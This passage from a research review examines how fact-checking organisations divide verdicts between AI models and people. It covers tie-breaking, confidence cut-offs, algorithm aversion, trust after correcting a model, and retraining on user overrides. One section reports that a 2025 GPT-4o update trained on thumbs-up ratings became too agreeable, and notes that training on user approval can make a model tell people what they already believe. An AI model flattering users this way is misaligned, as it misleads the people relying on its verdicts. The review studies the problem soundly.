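Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, to calculate what would have happened if people had worked in pairs under this tie-breaking rule. They compared this with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. Tie-breaking was more accurate in all ten datasets, and by 4.5 percentage points in the pooled data (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3).

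The gain from tie-breaking came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw the AI's advice switched to its correct answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker chose that answer 71% of the time. Tie-breaking did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of these cases, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice and could defend their own answer. Cases that a model gets wrong seem to mislead many people too. Tie-breaking still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

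The rule therefore depends on competent people. If the model were right 90% of the time and all three parties made mistakes independently, the final verdict would be more accurate than the model alone only if each person were right more than 75% of the time. If each person were right 80% of the time, the final verdict would be right 92.8% of the time, and about a quarter of the claims would need a second person. Since the second person sees only the disputed cases, it makes sense to give that job to the most experienced staff member.

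The dataset closest to fact-checking contains 40 political headlines. Tie-breaking gained 3 points on this dataset, but the interval runs from −4 to 10, so it may not have helped. It also took a lot of extra work, because 48% of the judgements needed a tie-breaker. The AI was ChatGPT 3.5, which correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but was unsure about 65% of the true ones. Berger and colleagues counted "unsure" as wrong, which put its accuracy at 52% and made disagreements common.

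A tie-breaker of this kind votes without seeing either side's reasons, so this is not adjudication as this reference uses the term. In DeepFact the auditor compared the two rationales, which suits fact-checking better because the verdict often depends on one document that only one side has found. However, a persuasive argument for the wrong verdict can mislead the auditor. Voting is better for accountability in one respect, because with two labels at least one person has always independently reached the verdict that the organisation publishes.

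### Testing the rules on Wikipedia statements

Agarwal and colleagues (updated August 2026) ran the most direct test of who should decide. They used about 42,000 statements from FEVEROUS, a dataset in which some annotators wrote statements based on Wikipedia text and tables and others labelled them. About 65% of the statements were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates against the labels.

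In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States judged 30 statements each. For each statement, they saw the model's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, then entered their own probability with a slider. Anything above 50% counted as "true". They earned 35 cents for every correct verdict, plus a chance of winning $20 that increased with the accuracy of their probabilities.

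Agarwal and colleagues used these judgements to estimate *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people judge correctly when the model gives them probability *x* of being true. They compared it with the accuracy of simply following the model. For example, when the calibrated model gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, following it means answering "false", which is right 80% of the time.

Overall, people were right 73.5% of the time and the model 73.3%, but the difference between them varied widely with the model's estimate of the chance that a claim was true. When that estimate was *x* = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while following the model would have been no better than chance. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people were right less often than the model, even though the screen effectively showed them its verdict.

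The main reason was overconfidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting the excess weight people gave their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their slight neglect of the model's would have added only 0.1. People also put in less effort when the model was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated 100% likely to be true than on one it rated 50%.

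### Five ways to divide the work

The function *V*(*x*) can be used to predict how other rules would perform without testing each one, provided that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Agarwal and colleagues made predictions for five rules and tested them in September 2024 with new participants, who handled 40 statements each.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
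|---|---|---|
| The model when it is confident; otherwise people, who see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| The model when it is confident; otherwise people, who don't see its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People always, seeing the model's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People always, seeing one of three signals (roughly "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true") | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People always, without the model's help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

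The predictions were all within 1.6 points. The largest error was for people working without help. They did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the model tend to be easy for people too.

When the model decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest, accuracy was 1.6 points higher than with the model alone (p < 0.001). Showing people the model's probability for the remaining statements made almost no difference (p = 0.44), since a probability near 50% gives them very little information. An organisation could therefore have people label those statements blind, without seeing the probability, with almost no loss of accuracy.

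Having a person decide the verdict on every statement, with the model's probability in view, was 2.6 points less accurate than the best rule. An organisation may accept this loss for the sake of accountability, but it should at least show people the model's probability, because without it their accuracy fell by about a further 3.5 points.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how well a formula could do by combining each person's stated probability with the model's. It reached 75.3%, barely more than the 74.9% from dividing up the statements. The gain is small for much the same reason as in the Bayesian example. One person's answer is seldom strong enough to reverse the verdict when the model is confident, and it already decides the verdict when the model is undecided.

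### What happens with a better model

GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024 but is now far behind. Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web, on a random sample of 5,000 statements. They assumed that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, and recruited no new participants.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
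|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People always decide, seeing its probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, human involvement barely improves accuracy on this task. People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but on most of these they would be only slightly more accurate than the model. Letting them decide every statement would now lower accuracy by more than three points.

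Even the small remaining gain may overstate how much people would help. Part of their advantage over GPT-4o presumably came from searching the web, which it couldn't do. If GPT-5.6 Sol has searched and is still undecided, the statement is probably hard for anyone, and a person with a search engine may not reach 62%. But these were members of the public who typically spent less than a minute on a statement, and professional fact-checkers might do considerably better.

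Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which the model disagreed with the reference label and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If the same share holds for all the disagreements, the model was clearly wrong on only about 5% of all the statements, though a sample of 20 makes this a very rough estimate.

### From Wikipedia to contested news

FEVEROUS statements resemble some of the claims that fact-checkers handle. Many public claims are about a date, a number or who held which office, and someone can settle them by finding the right page. For such claims, the experiment is good evidence that people should usually not override a confident, calibrated model's verdict.

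Contested news claims differ from the annotators' statements in ways that matter for the choice of rule. The annotators wrote each statement from a Wikipedia page, so evidence for most of them exists and is easy to find. Agarwal and colleagues also removed statements without enough evidence for a verdict, along with many whose truth changes over time. A claim about this morning's explosion may fall into both groups. The only evidence may come from a witness nobody has phoned yet, which gives a reporter an advantage that the model can't make up by searching.

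The statements are also politically neutral, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, and participants had no reason to want a particular answer. With a claim about immigration or a candidate's record, some people will overrule the model because they dislike its verdict. This would lower override precision and strengthen the case against always letting one person overrule the model. But the model may also be less accurate or less well calibrated on such claims, which would strengthen the case for human review. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

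Newsrooms therefore shouldn't copy the cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69 into their software, but the method is easier to transfer. An organisation can take past claims with carefully checked labels, group them by the model's probability, and compare its own fact-checkers' accuracy with the model's in each group. It should do this separately for different kinds of claims, because fact-checkers may improve greatly on the model's verdicts about breaking news but not at all on those about election dates.

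## How the power to overrule affects trust and later use

A rule for settling disagreements is only useful if people keep using the model. Newsroom staff may stop using even a well-calibrated tool after a few bad verdicts. Letting people overrule the model may keep them using it, and forecasting research provides decent evidence for this. But there is also evidence that people who correct a model come to think less of it.

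### Trust, satisfaction, use and reliance

Researchers measure several things when they study trust in a model. Some measure stated trust by asking people how much they trust the model or how accurate they think it is. Some ask how satisfied people were with the way they worked. Others record whether people choose to use the model again. The hardest thing to measure is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong.

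A person can score high on one of these and low on another. Suppose two fact-checkers each review the same 100 true-or-false verdicts from a model, of which 90 are right. The first accepts them all and ends up with 90 correct verdicts. The second overrules eight, six of them rightly, and ends up with 94. Both used the model for every claim. The second might well report trusting it less after catching six of its mistakes, but relied on it more appropriately.

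A fact-checking organisation should care most about appropriate reliance. Unfortunately, most of the research on the power to overrule measures something else.

### Adjusting a forecast

People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own mistakes are bigger. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers.

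In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentiles of 20 real high school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told everyone that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate predictions earned a bonus of up to $5. Before starting, three of the four groups had to choose between the model's predictions and their own.

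| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Use them unchanged | 32% |
| Change each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 by any amount | 73% |

The fourth group saw every forecast and could use it as much or as little as they liked, without first choosing whether to use the model. The group that couldn't change the forecasts made larger errors than each of the other three, because most of its members had chosen to work without the model.

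The second study, with 816 people online, tested how much control people need. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose it. When they could change each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. Two percentiles is very little for a model that is typically off by 17.5, so people can't have chosen it mainly because they expected to fix its errors. Those who could move a forecast by two percentiles moved it by only 1.3 on average.

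People are more willing to use forecasts they can adjust, whether the forecasts come from a model or a person. In a supplementary study with about 2,000 people, the chance to make small adjustments raised the share choosing the model's forecasts from 46% to 69% and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

People who chose the model didn't necessarily think more highly of it. In the first two studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences between the groups in their confidence in the model or their estimates of its error. So if more staff use a tool when they can adjust it, they don't necessarily trust its answers more.

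### Choosing the model again

In those two studies, people chose before they had used the model. The third study looked at what people chose after using it. Its 818 participants made two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could change each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. Everyone then learned their average error and chose how to make their forecasts in the second round.

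People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, but not significantly more confident that it had produced good forecasts. Having this control also made people more willing to use the model without any adjustments in the second round, when 30% of them chose to do so, compared with 12% of those who had no control in the first round. Few people in any group (11% to 19%) chose to ignore the model altogether.

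An earlier version of the paper also reports that, after people learned of their errors, only those who had been unable to change the forecasts became significantly less satisfied and less confident, even though their errors had, if anything, been the smallest.

Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison between 30% and 12%. People who had to use the model's forecasts made none of their own in the first round, so they never found out how badly they would have done. That may have made them keener to rely on their own judgement later. Professional fact-checkers already know how hard checking claims is, so the difference might be smaller for them.

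Being able to adjust the model's forecasts did not make them better. In the first round, people who could change the forecasts freely made significantly larger errors than people who had to leave them unchanged. In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who chose limited adjustments, 18.2 for those who left the model's forecasts unchanged, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who worked alone. People chose their own method, so these averages partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. Still, adjusting freely seems to be worse than following the model and better than working without it.

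### From forecasts to verdicts

A true-or-false verdict can't be adjusted slightly, as a forecast can be when it is moved by two percentiles. The closest equivalent to an override in these studies is therefore the permission to change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

In a second test, reported in the earlier version of the paper, 1,040 people estimated how US states rank by number of departing airline passengers. Letting people overrule 10 forecasts raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%. But this group was no more accurate than the one that couldn't change anything, partly because people who chose the model made large changes to the forecasts they overruled. Another group could change every forecast by up to five ranks. They chose the model about as often (75%), and their forecasts were somewhat more accurate, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

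A fact-checking tool could give people more limited control, for example by letting them lower the confidence shown next to a verdict from 90% to 80% but not change the label. This might satisfy some of their desire for control with little loss of accuracy. However, none of the forecasting studies tested this, and a fact-checker who is sure that a verdict is wrong would presumably find the restriction infuriating.

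Letting fact-checkers overrule a model can be worthwhile even if their overrides make it less accurate, provided that it persuades enough of them to use the model. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and fact-checkers working alone are right 75% of the time. If they can't overrule the model and only 47% of them use it, their average accuracy is 82%. If they can overrule it, 70% use it, and their overrides lower its accuracy to 87%, the average rises to 83%. In this example, allowing overrides is worthwhile until they lower the model's accuracy to about 85%.

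The argument holds only where people are free to refuse the model. If an editor can require everyone to follow it, average accuracy without overrides is 90%, and harmful overrides can only reduce that. The first round of the third study had this setup, and free adjustment made the forecasts worse. Such an editor needs a different reason to allow overrides, such as accountability or the chance that a fact-checker knows something the model doesn't.

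### Attempts to repeat the finding

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the test of adjustable predictions and only partly confirmed the earlier result. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and noted that such studies are difficult to reproduce with online participants.

They then tested the effect of giving people control over how developers build the model. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced their aversion to the model, but letting them change its inputs did not. People who had control over both the model's design and its predictions were no more willing to use it than people who had only one. The two researchers had already written in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) that involving users does not always make them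 rely on the model more. The result about inputs may not apply to fact-checking tools with sliders, because choosing which factors go into a model's training is quite different from correcting its interpretation of an article.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) confirmed this more clearly in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 people to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. The scheme hired out an average of 190 bikes an hour, and the model was typically off by about 80.

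| What people could do with the model's predictions | Share who chose the model | Average error (bikes) |
|---|---|---|
| Use them unchanged | 51% | 128 |
| Change each one by up to 50 bikes | 74% | 110 |
| Change them freely | No choice offered | 100 |

The difference between 51% and 74% is significant (p = 0.003) and similar to the one in Dietvorst and colleagues' second study. Both groups that could change the predictions were also significantly more accurate than the group that couldn't.

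In this study, free adjustment did at least as well as limited adjustment. One likely reason is that everyone in the free group saw the model's predictions, whereas a quarter of the limited group had chosen not to use the model and never saw them. All three groups did worse than the model on average, but 68 individuals beat it, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Each person made only 20 predictions, so some of the 68 were probably lucky.

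Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would use the model more if they could see how it worked. Half of the participants saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the predicted number of bikes. Among participants who had a choice, 64% of those who saw the charts chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't (p = 0.72). The charts may have reduced errors slightly, but the researchers calculated that reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 1,300 participants.

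This is a weak reason to give up on explanations in fact-checking. People saw the charts before they started, and the charts described the model in general. The professionals Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted instead to see the passage or video frame behind a particular verdict. An explanation can also be worth having for readers, even if it doesn't make staff use the tool.

### When correcting a model lowers trust

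The forecasting studies suggest that people like a model better when they can change its answers. But in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that giving feedback to a simulated system for detecting objects in images lowered people's trust in it and their impression of its accuracy. This happened whether or not the system became more accurate in response.

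Ragan and colleagues (2026) replicated and narrowed this finding in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. They ran three experiments on tasks with objective and subjective answers. When a task had an objectively correct answer, giving feedback again lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved.

Lower trust isn't always bad. If people believe a system is right 95% of the time when it is right 80%, correcting its verdicts may bring their estimate closer to the truth. A fact-checker who expects errors may also catch more of them. Lower trust is a problem when a model has improved but people still rate it lower, because they may then overrule verdicts that are now right, or stop using the model.

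Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, found that people trusted an AI content moderator more when they could give feedback to the algorithm, because it increased their sense of agency. The study concerned trust in the moderator, so it doesn't show whether people became better at spotting its mistakes. In Penn State's account of the research, Molina suggested that future work could help people understand AI as well as trust it.

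### What could explain the difference

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the studies measured different things. Honeycutt and colleagues asked people for their opinions of a system after they had corrected it. Dietvorst and colleagues' first two studies recorded a choice people made before using the model. Someone can have a low opinion of a model and still prefer a version they can correct.

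Their third study is harder to reconcile with the image experiment. After the second round, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts in the first round rated the model more highly, relative to themselves, than people who hadn't.

What people get in return for a correction may matter. In the forecasting studies, an adjustment changed the forecast that determined the person's pay. A correction meant to improve a system for later offers less immediate benefit and can feel like unpaid work. Fact-checking involves both kinds of correction. A professional whose override becomes the published verdict has real control, while a reader who clicks "report an error" and sees nothing change has only helped someone else. But Molina and Sundar's result suggests that people don't always resent giving feedback, so this can't be the whole explanation.

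I think the visibility of errors probably matters more.

In the forecasting studies, participants never saw the right answer for individual students, and in the third study they learned only their average error at the end of a round. Someone who moved a forecast from the 60th to the 65th percentile could not tell whether the model had been wrong. People correcting an object detector, by contrast, can see at once that it has missed a car, and they have to look for more mistakes to correct, so every correction reminds them that the system failed.

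The later experiments by Ragan and colleagues fit this explanation, since trust fell on tasks with an objectively correct answer. Whether a post is offensive is more a matter of judgement, so users who disagree with a moderation algorithm may feel that they are expressing a preference rather than finding a fault in it. That could be why feedback raised trust in Molina and Sundar's study, although the studies differ in many other ways.

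Most fact-checking is closer to object detection than to content moderation, because a fact-checker who opens the article about the birthday invoice can see that the model misread it. Claims that involve a lot of opinion, such as the one that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable", are closer to content moderation. If visible errors do cause the loss of trust, a tool that makes its mistakes easy to find will lose some of its users' trust for a good reason.

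People's willingness to use a model may also depend on whether they expect it to improve. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn made people more willing to use it.

This makes it surprising that real improvement didn't restore trust in the image experiment. Perhaps people didn't notice it. If a fact-checker reviews 20 verdicts a day and the model's error rate falls from 10% to 8%, the average number of errors falls from 2 a day to 1.6, which hardly anyone would notice without keeping count. Developers may have to point out the improvement, for example by listing past mistakes that the new version gets right. They should claim improvement only when it's true. Many override menus just store the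 person's verdict, so a message such as "Thanks, the model will learn from this" would be false.

### Giving up on a fact-checker after one mistake

Nguyen-Truong and colleagues observed how trust changes during actual fact-checking. Their 22 participants used the browser extension described earlier to check an article about the film industry against a dataset of 1,724 films. They could ask an automatic checker for a verdict, question an AI chatbot, look through the data in a table or build their own charts. Each person spent about 24 minutes on the task in a single session.

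After the automatic checker got an early verdict wrong, one participant gave up on it for the rest of the session and relied mainly on charts. This person could always submit their own verdict, so the power to overrule the checker wasn't enough to keep them using it. Another participant started with charts but gradually let the checker run in the background.

Whether giving up was reasonable depends partly on how good the checker was. The researchers had planted six claims in the article and could compare 79 of the participants' verdicts with the checker's and with their own.

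| Type of claim | Verdicts compared | Checker agreed with researchers | Participants agreed with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Impossible to verify from the data | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

A difference of four verdicts, on only six claims, is very weak evidence of whether people or the checker were more accurate. The checker's weakness on misleading claims is more informative. It labelled many of them "verified", so a sensible user might have kept using it but double-checked any claim it gave that label. Users who abandoned the checker avoided these mistakes but lost a quick second opinion.

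Charts wouldn't necessarily have helped with the hardest claim, which caused most of the errors. Its conclusion, that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, was based on a true statistic, that dramas have the highest average rating. A chart of the ratings would confirm the statistic, but a reader would still have to notice that the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

For 12 of the 22 participants, trust grew when different tools agreed and shrank when they didn't. One lost confidence when the checker and the chatbot calculated different correlations for the same claim. This is a reasonable way to judge a tool, but the checker and the chatbot both ran on GPT-4.1, so they could easily make the same mistake, and their agreement deserved less weight than some participants gave it. Comparing the checker's verdict with a chart built directly from the data was a better test, and participants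 opened the chart builder after an automatic check 55 times.

Participants were also very confident in their verdicts, averaging 6.35 out of 7. They were mostly young, had university degrees and used AI daily, so other readers may behave differently. Because everyone could set their own verdict, the study can't show whether having that power made them trust the AI more or less.

### Ten days after using an AI assistant

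People who can overrule a model also need the skill to tell when they should. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested whether using an AI fact-checking assistant leaves people better at checking claims without it.

The experiment included 961 adults in the United States. One group explored evidence with the assistant, choosing what it should look for, such as earlier fact-checks or arguments on both sides. A second group got a suggested verdict with its sources. A third searched for evidence on their own, and a fourth read unrelated news. About ten days later, 601 people returned and judged five claims they had not seen before, without the assistant.

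| Group | Accuracy straight after the task | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Explored evidence with the assistant | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Got a verdict from the assistant | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Searched on their own | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

The assistant helped a lot at the time, but on new claims its users later did no better than people who had only read the news. They did remember something about the claims they had already checked, which both groups of users judged correctly about 58% of the time after ten days, compared with 49% for the news readers.

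The assistant's users did not do significantly worse than the news readers on new claims either, so the study doesn't show that such tools erode people's skills. A smaller study by Rani and colleagues, which Churina and colleagues cite, is more worrying, though only 67 people completed it. Persuasive conversations with an AI about news improved people's accuracy immediately, but their unassisted accuracy had declined significantly four weeks later.

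The result for people who searched on their own is striking but less secure. Churina and colleagues recruited this group later rather than assigning people to it at random, and only 46% of its members came back, compared with 67% to 75% of the others. People who return for a demanding task may be better at it. Those who returned had already been right about 76% of the time in the first session, so they mostly maintained their performance rather than improving it. Churina and colleagues report that the group's advantage remains after a pessimistic correction for the dropouts, but this can't rule out differences that came from recruiting the group separately.

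The group that did best enjoyed its follow-up session least, rating it 3.5 out of 5, while every other batch of sessions averaged at least 4.4. A newsroom that chooses the tool its staff like best could therefore end up with one that teaches them very little.

Both groups with the assistant gave their own final verdicts and were free to disagree with it, but they evidently didn't learn to check new claims alone. Regular practice without the model might help, and fact-checkers already get some of this practice if their organisation collects blind labels on uncertain claims. The benefit may be smaller for professionals, who have usually checked hundreds of claims before they see the tool.

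None of the studies described here followed people for months as they did their normal work with a deployed fact-checking tool they could overrule. The participant who gave up on the automatic checker worked without it only for the rest of a short session. If they had faced a full day's claims, they might have gone back to it the next morning. Someone who uses the same tool for a year has far more opportunity to learn where it goes wrong, but also more time to get used to clicking "accept".

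## Using overrides to improve the model

A correction improves the model only if something carries it into later verdicts. There are four main ways to do this.

| Route | What the correction can change | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored exception | The verdict on this claim and on any claim the software matches to it | At once | Delete the entry |
| Example in the prompt | Any verdict the model reaches with that prompt | At the next check | Remove the example |
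| Confidence threshold | Which claims go to a person | At the next check, but setting it takes many labelled claims | Restore the old number |
| Retraining | Any verdict | After training and testing, which can take a night or several weeks | Restore an earlier version of the model |

A stored exception locks the verdict but doesn't fix the cause of the mistake. If the model misread the article about the birthday invoice because its headline was a question, it will probably misread the next article that has a question as its headline.

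Including an overridden case in the prompt as an example might prevent the model from repeating the mistake. The software shows the model the old claim, the article and the correct verdict before it judges a new claim. However, the model may overgeneralize from the example and start treating every headline with a question mark as support.

Changing the confidence threshold changes who decides a claim but leaves the model's verdicts the same. If people turn out to be right in most disputes over verdicts given with 60% to 70% confidence, the organisation can send all such claims to them. It needs more than a handful of disputes to establish this, because someone who is right half the time has a 17% chance of being right in at least seven out of ten.

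Retraining is the hardest to undo because nobody can delete a single bad correction from a trained model. Developers have to go back to an earlier version, which also loses the good corrections, and retrain without the bad one.

### Corrections in the prompt

A correction in the prompt clearly helps a model repair the answer it refers to. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 cases from real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are approximate, because another model classified each problem as fixed or not, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on these conversations. On answers with planted errors, where the checks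 were much more reliable, feedback raised the share from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one.

The experiment tested repairs to the same answer, not whether a correction to one claim improves the verdict on the next.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out real cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, then asked a strong model which revision was better. It chose the fixed one 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% of the time for the smaller model's. A team that relies on a model to judge whether corrections helped could therefore discard real improvements.

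### Training on what users say

Results for retraining are more mixed. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained four models on 14,000 real conversations in which users had replied to an answer. Their method asks how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer if it had already seen the user's reply:

signal = log(probability with the reply / probability without it)

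Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 50% to 10%, the signal is log(0.2), or about −1.6, so training makes that word less likely in future.

A model with 8 billion parameters improved on all five benchmark scores. Its score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. A smaller model gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9 to 46.1), but its score on hard maths and coding questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

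The formula does not test whether the user is right, which is a worry for fact-checking. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method trains the model to give users what they want. That is fine when a user wants a shorter answer, but when a user wrongly insists that a claim is true, it would train the model to give the wrong verdict.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were less successful. They had a stronger model rewrite answers to address users' complaints, then trained a model on the results. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They also found that simply promoting answers that users praised and suppressing those they criticised can make a model worse. Some of the praise came from users who were pleased that the model had agreed to an inappropriate request.

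Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update included several changes, among them a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version was too agreeable. OpenAI concluded that the changes may have caused this in combination, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to The Decoder, OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. An agreeable fact-checking model would be nearly useless, because people would get back the verdict they already believed.

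None of these studies trained a model on professional fact-checkers' overrides, which should be better than casual reactions but still contain mistakes.

### Wrong corrections and hidden errors

In the example of 1,000 claims, 45 of the 105 overrides were wrong, and another 40 errors went unnoticed among the 895 accepted verdicts. The quality of the training data depends heavily on how the developers handle these overrides and acceptances.

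| Training data | Labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides only, as entered | 105 | 57% |
| All final verdicts | 1,000 | 91.5% |
| All final verdicts, with the overrides adjudicated | 1,000 | 96% |

The last row assumes that adjudication always finds the right answer. Under that assumption, reviewing about a tenth of the claims removes more than half of the wrong labels, but it can't correct the 40 errors that everyone accepted.

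Training on overrides alone is the worst choice because 43% of them are wrong and because it leaves out all the verdicts that people rightly accepted. If most overrides change "true" to "false", the model may simply learn to answer "false" more often.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, found that training on even a few failed attempts can do lasting damage to a model. A small model practised shopping tasks with simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts judged successful. When the true outcomes were used to select these attempts, its score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. In 20 other runs, a second model judged success from the users' reactions. In seven of these runs, the small model trained on a failed attempt on the first night, typically because a user had politely thanked it before giving up. Six of the seven ended with a score of 3 or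 less.

The second model later improved at telling thanks from approval, and four of five runs did well for two weeks. But by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. Few of their lessons were wrong, and Kongsilp doesn't know why they fell.

Results were worse on customer-service tasks, because the customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking. They sincerely thanked it even when it had failed, and 80% of its training examples came from failed tasks. After training, the larger of the two models completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Even a version trained only on true successes fell to 13%. About three quarters of that version's training examples concerned airlines, and it improved on airline tasks while getting worse at others.

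These models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and in the shopping runs they mostly learned just to complete a purchase. One bad correction wouldn't make a large fact-checking model collapse. But a reader who accepts a verdict without opening the sources is in the same position as the airline customer, and their acceptance is very little evidence that the verdict is right.

### Errors that nobody reviews

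Organisations with limited time naturally review the claims that look doubtful. This works well for finding errors, but it gives a poor estimate of how many there are overall.

Suppose the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, with 60 of the errors among 200 low-confidence claims and 40 among the other 800. A team that reviews only the low-confidence claims finds an error rate of 30%. If it assumes the model is right on the rest, it estimates an overall error rate of 6%, when the true rate is 10%. Retraining on the reviewed claims also gives the model no examples of the 40 errors it made with confidence. The same problems arise if reviewers check claims from unfamiliar websites but never those from respected newspapers.

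Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, studied how to choose which answers to send to an editor. Their software estimates the chance that the editor would change each answer, and sends those above a threshold. After each batch it adjusts the threshold:

new threshold = old threshold + step × (share left unchanged − target share)

If the editor leaves 80% of the answers unchanged, with a target of 50% and a step of 0.1, the threshold rises by 0.03 and the software becomes more selective about which answers it sends to the editor. In tests on four sets of questions, the best version generally missed fewer errors than a language model that picked the answers for review directly. But Mirrokni and colleagues could count the missed errors only because they had the correct answers to every question. In real use, nobody sees the errors among the answers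 that the software skips. They also didn't test whether training on the corrections improved the model.

A random sample fills the gap. In the example, the team could draw 100 of the 800 unreviewed claims and check them carefully. If it finds five errors, the estimated error rate for all the claims is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

With only 100 claims in the sample, the 95% interval runs from roughly 7% to 13%. Quadrupling the sample would halve its width.

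The sample needs blind labels, because people who see the model's verdict will miss some of its errors. But blind labels contain mistakes too. If the model is wrong on a share *e* of claims and the reviewer on a share *f*, their mistakes are independent and there are only two labels, they disagree on a share

*D* = *e*(1 − *f*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

With *e* at 10% and *f* at 20%, they disagree on 26% of claims. Counting every disagreement against the model would make it look more than twice as bad as it is. Adjudicating the disagreements finds the 8% of claims where only the model was wrong, but misses the 2% where both were. If the team knows *f* from claims with established answers, it can recover the full rate:

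*e* = (*D* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*) = 0.06 / 0.6 = 10%

When people and models tend to make the same mistakes, this formula gives too low a figure.

### A model trained on one person's judgements

*Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant experiment on learning from corrections. Each participant got a personal model that learned only from their own judgements of tweets about COVID-19 and predicted how they would judge other tweets.

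Participants labelled the tweets in three feeds of 26 as accurate or inaccurate, rated their confidence and gave reasons for at least three judgements per feed. Their judgements on the first feed were used to train two identical copies of the model. One copy then made predictions on the second feed that the participant couldn't see, while the other copy's predictions appeared next to the tweets in the third. Each copy retrained after every four new judgements. The researchers randomly assigned tweets to the second and third feeds for each person, so neither copy had an easier task on average.

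The analysis covered 50 people, excluding 11 for whom a software bug had stopped the retraining. Participants agreed with the model's predictions 65.6% of the time when the predictions were hidden and 74.7% of the time when they were visible. Seeing a prediction multiplied the odds of agreeing with it by 1.60 (95% interval 1.33 to 1.92). This is remarkable because everything the model had learned about COVID-19 came from the participant, whose task was to correct it. Agreement didn't make people significantly more confident, though.

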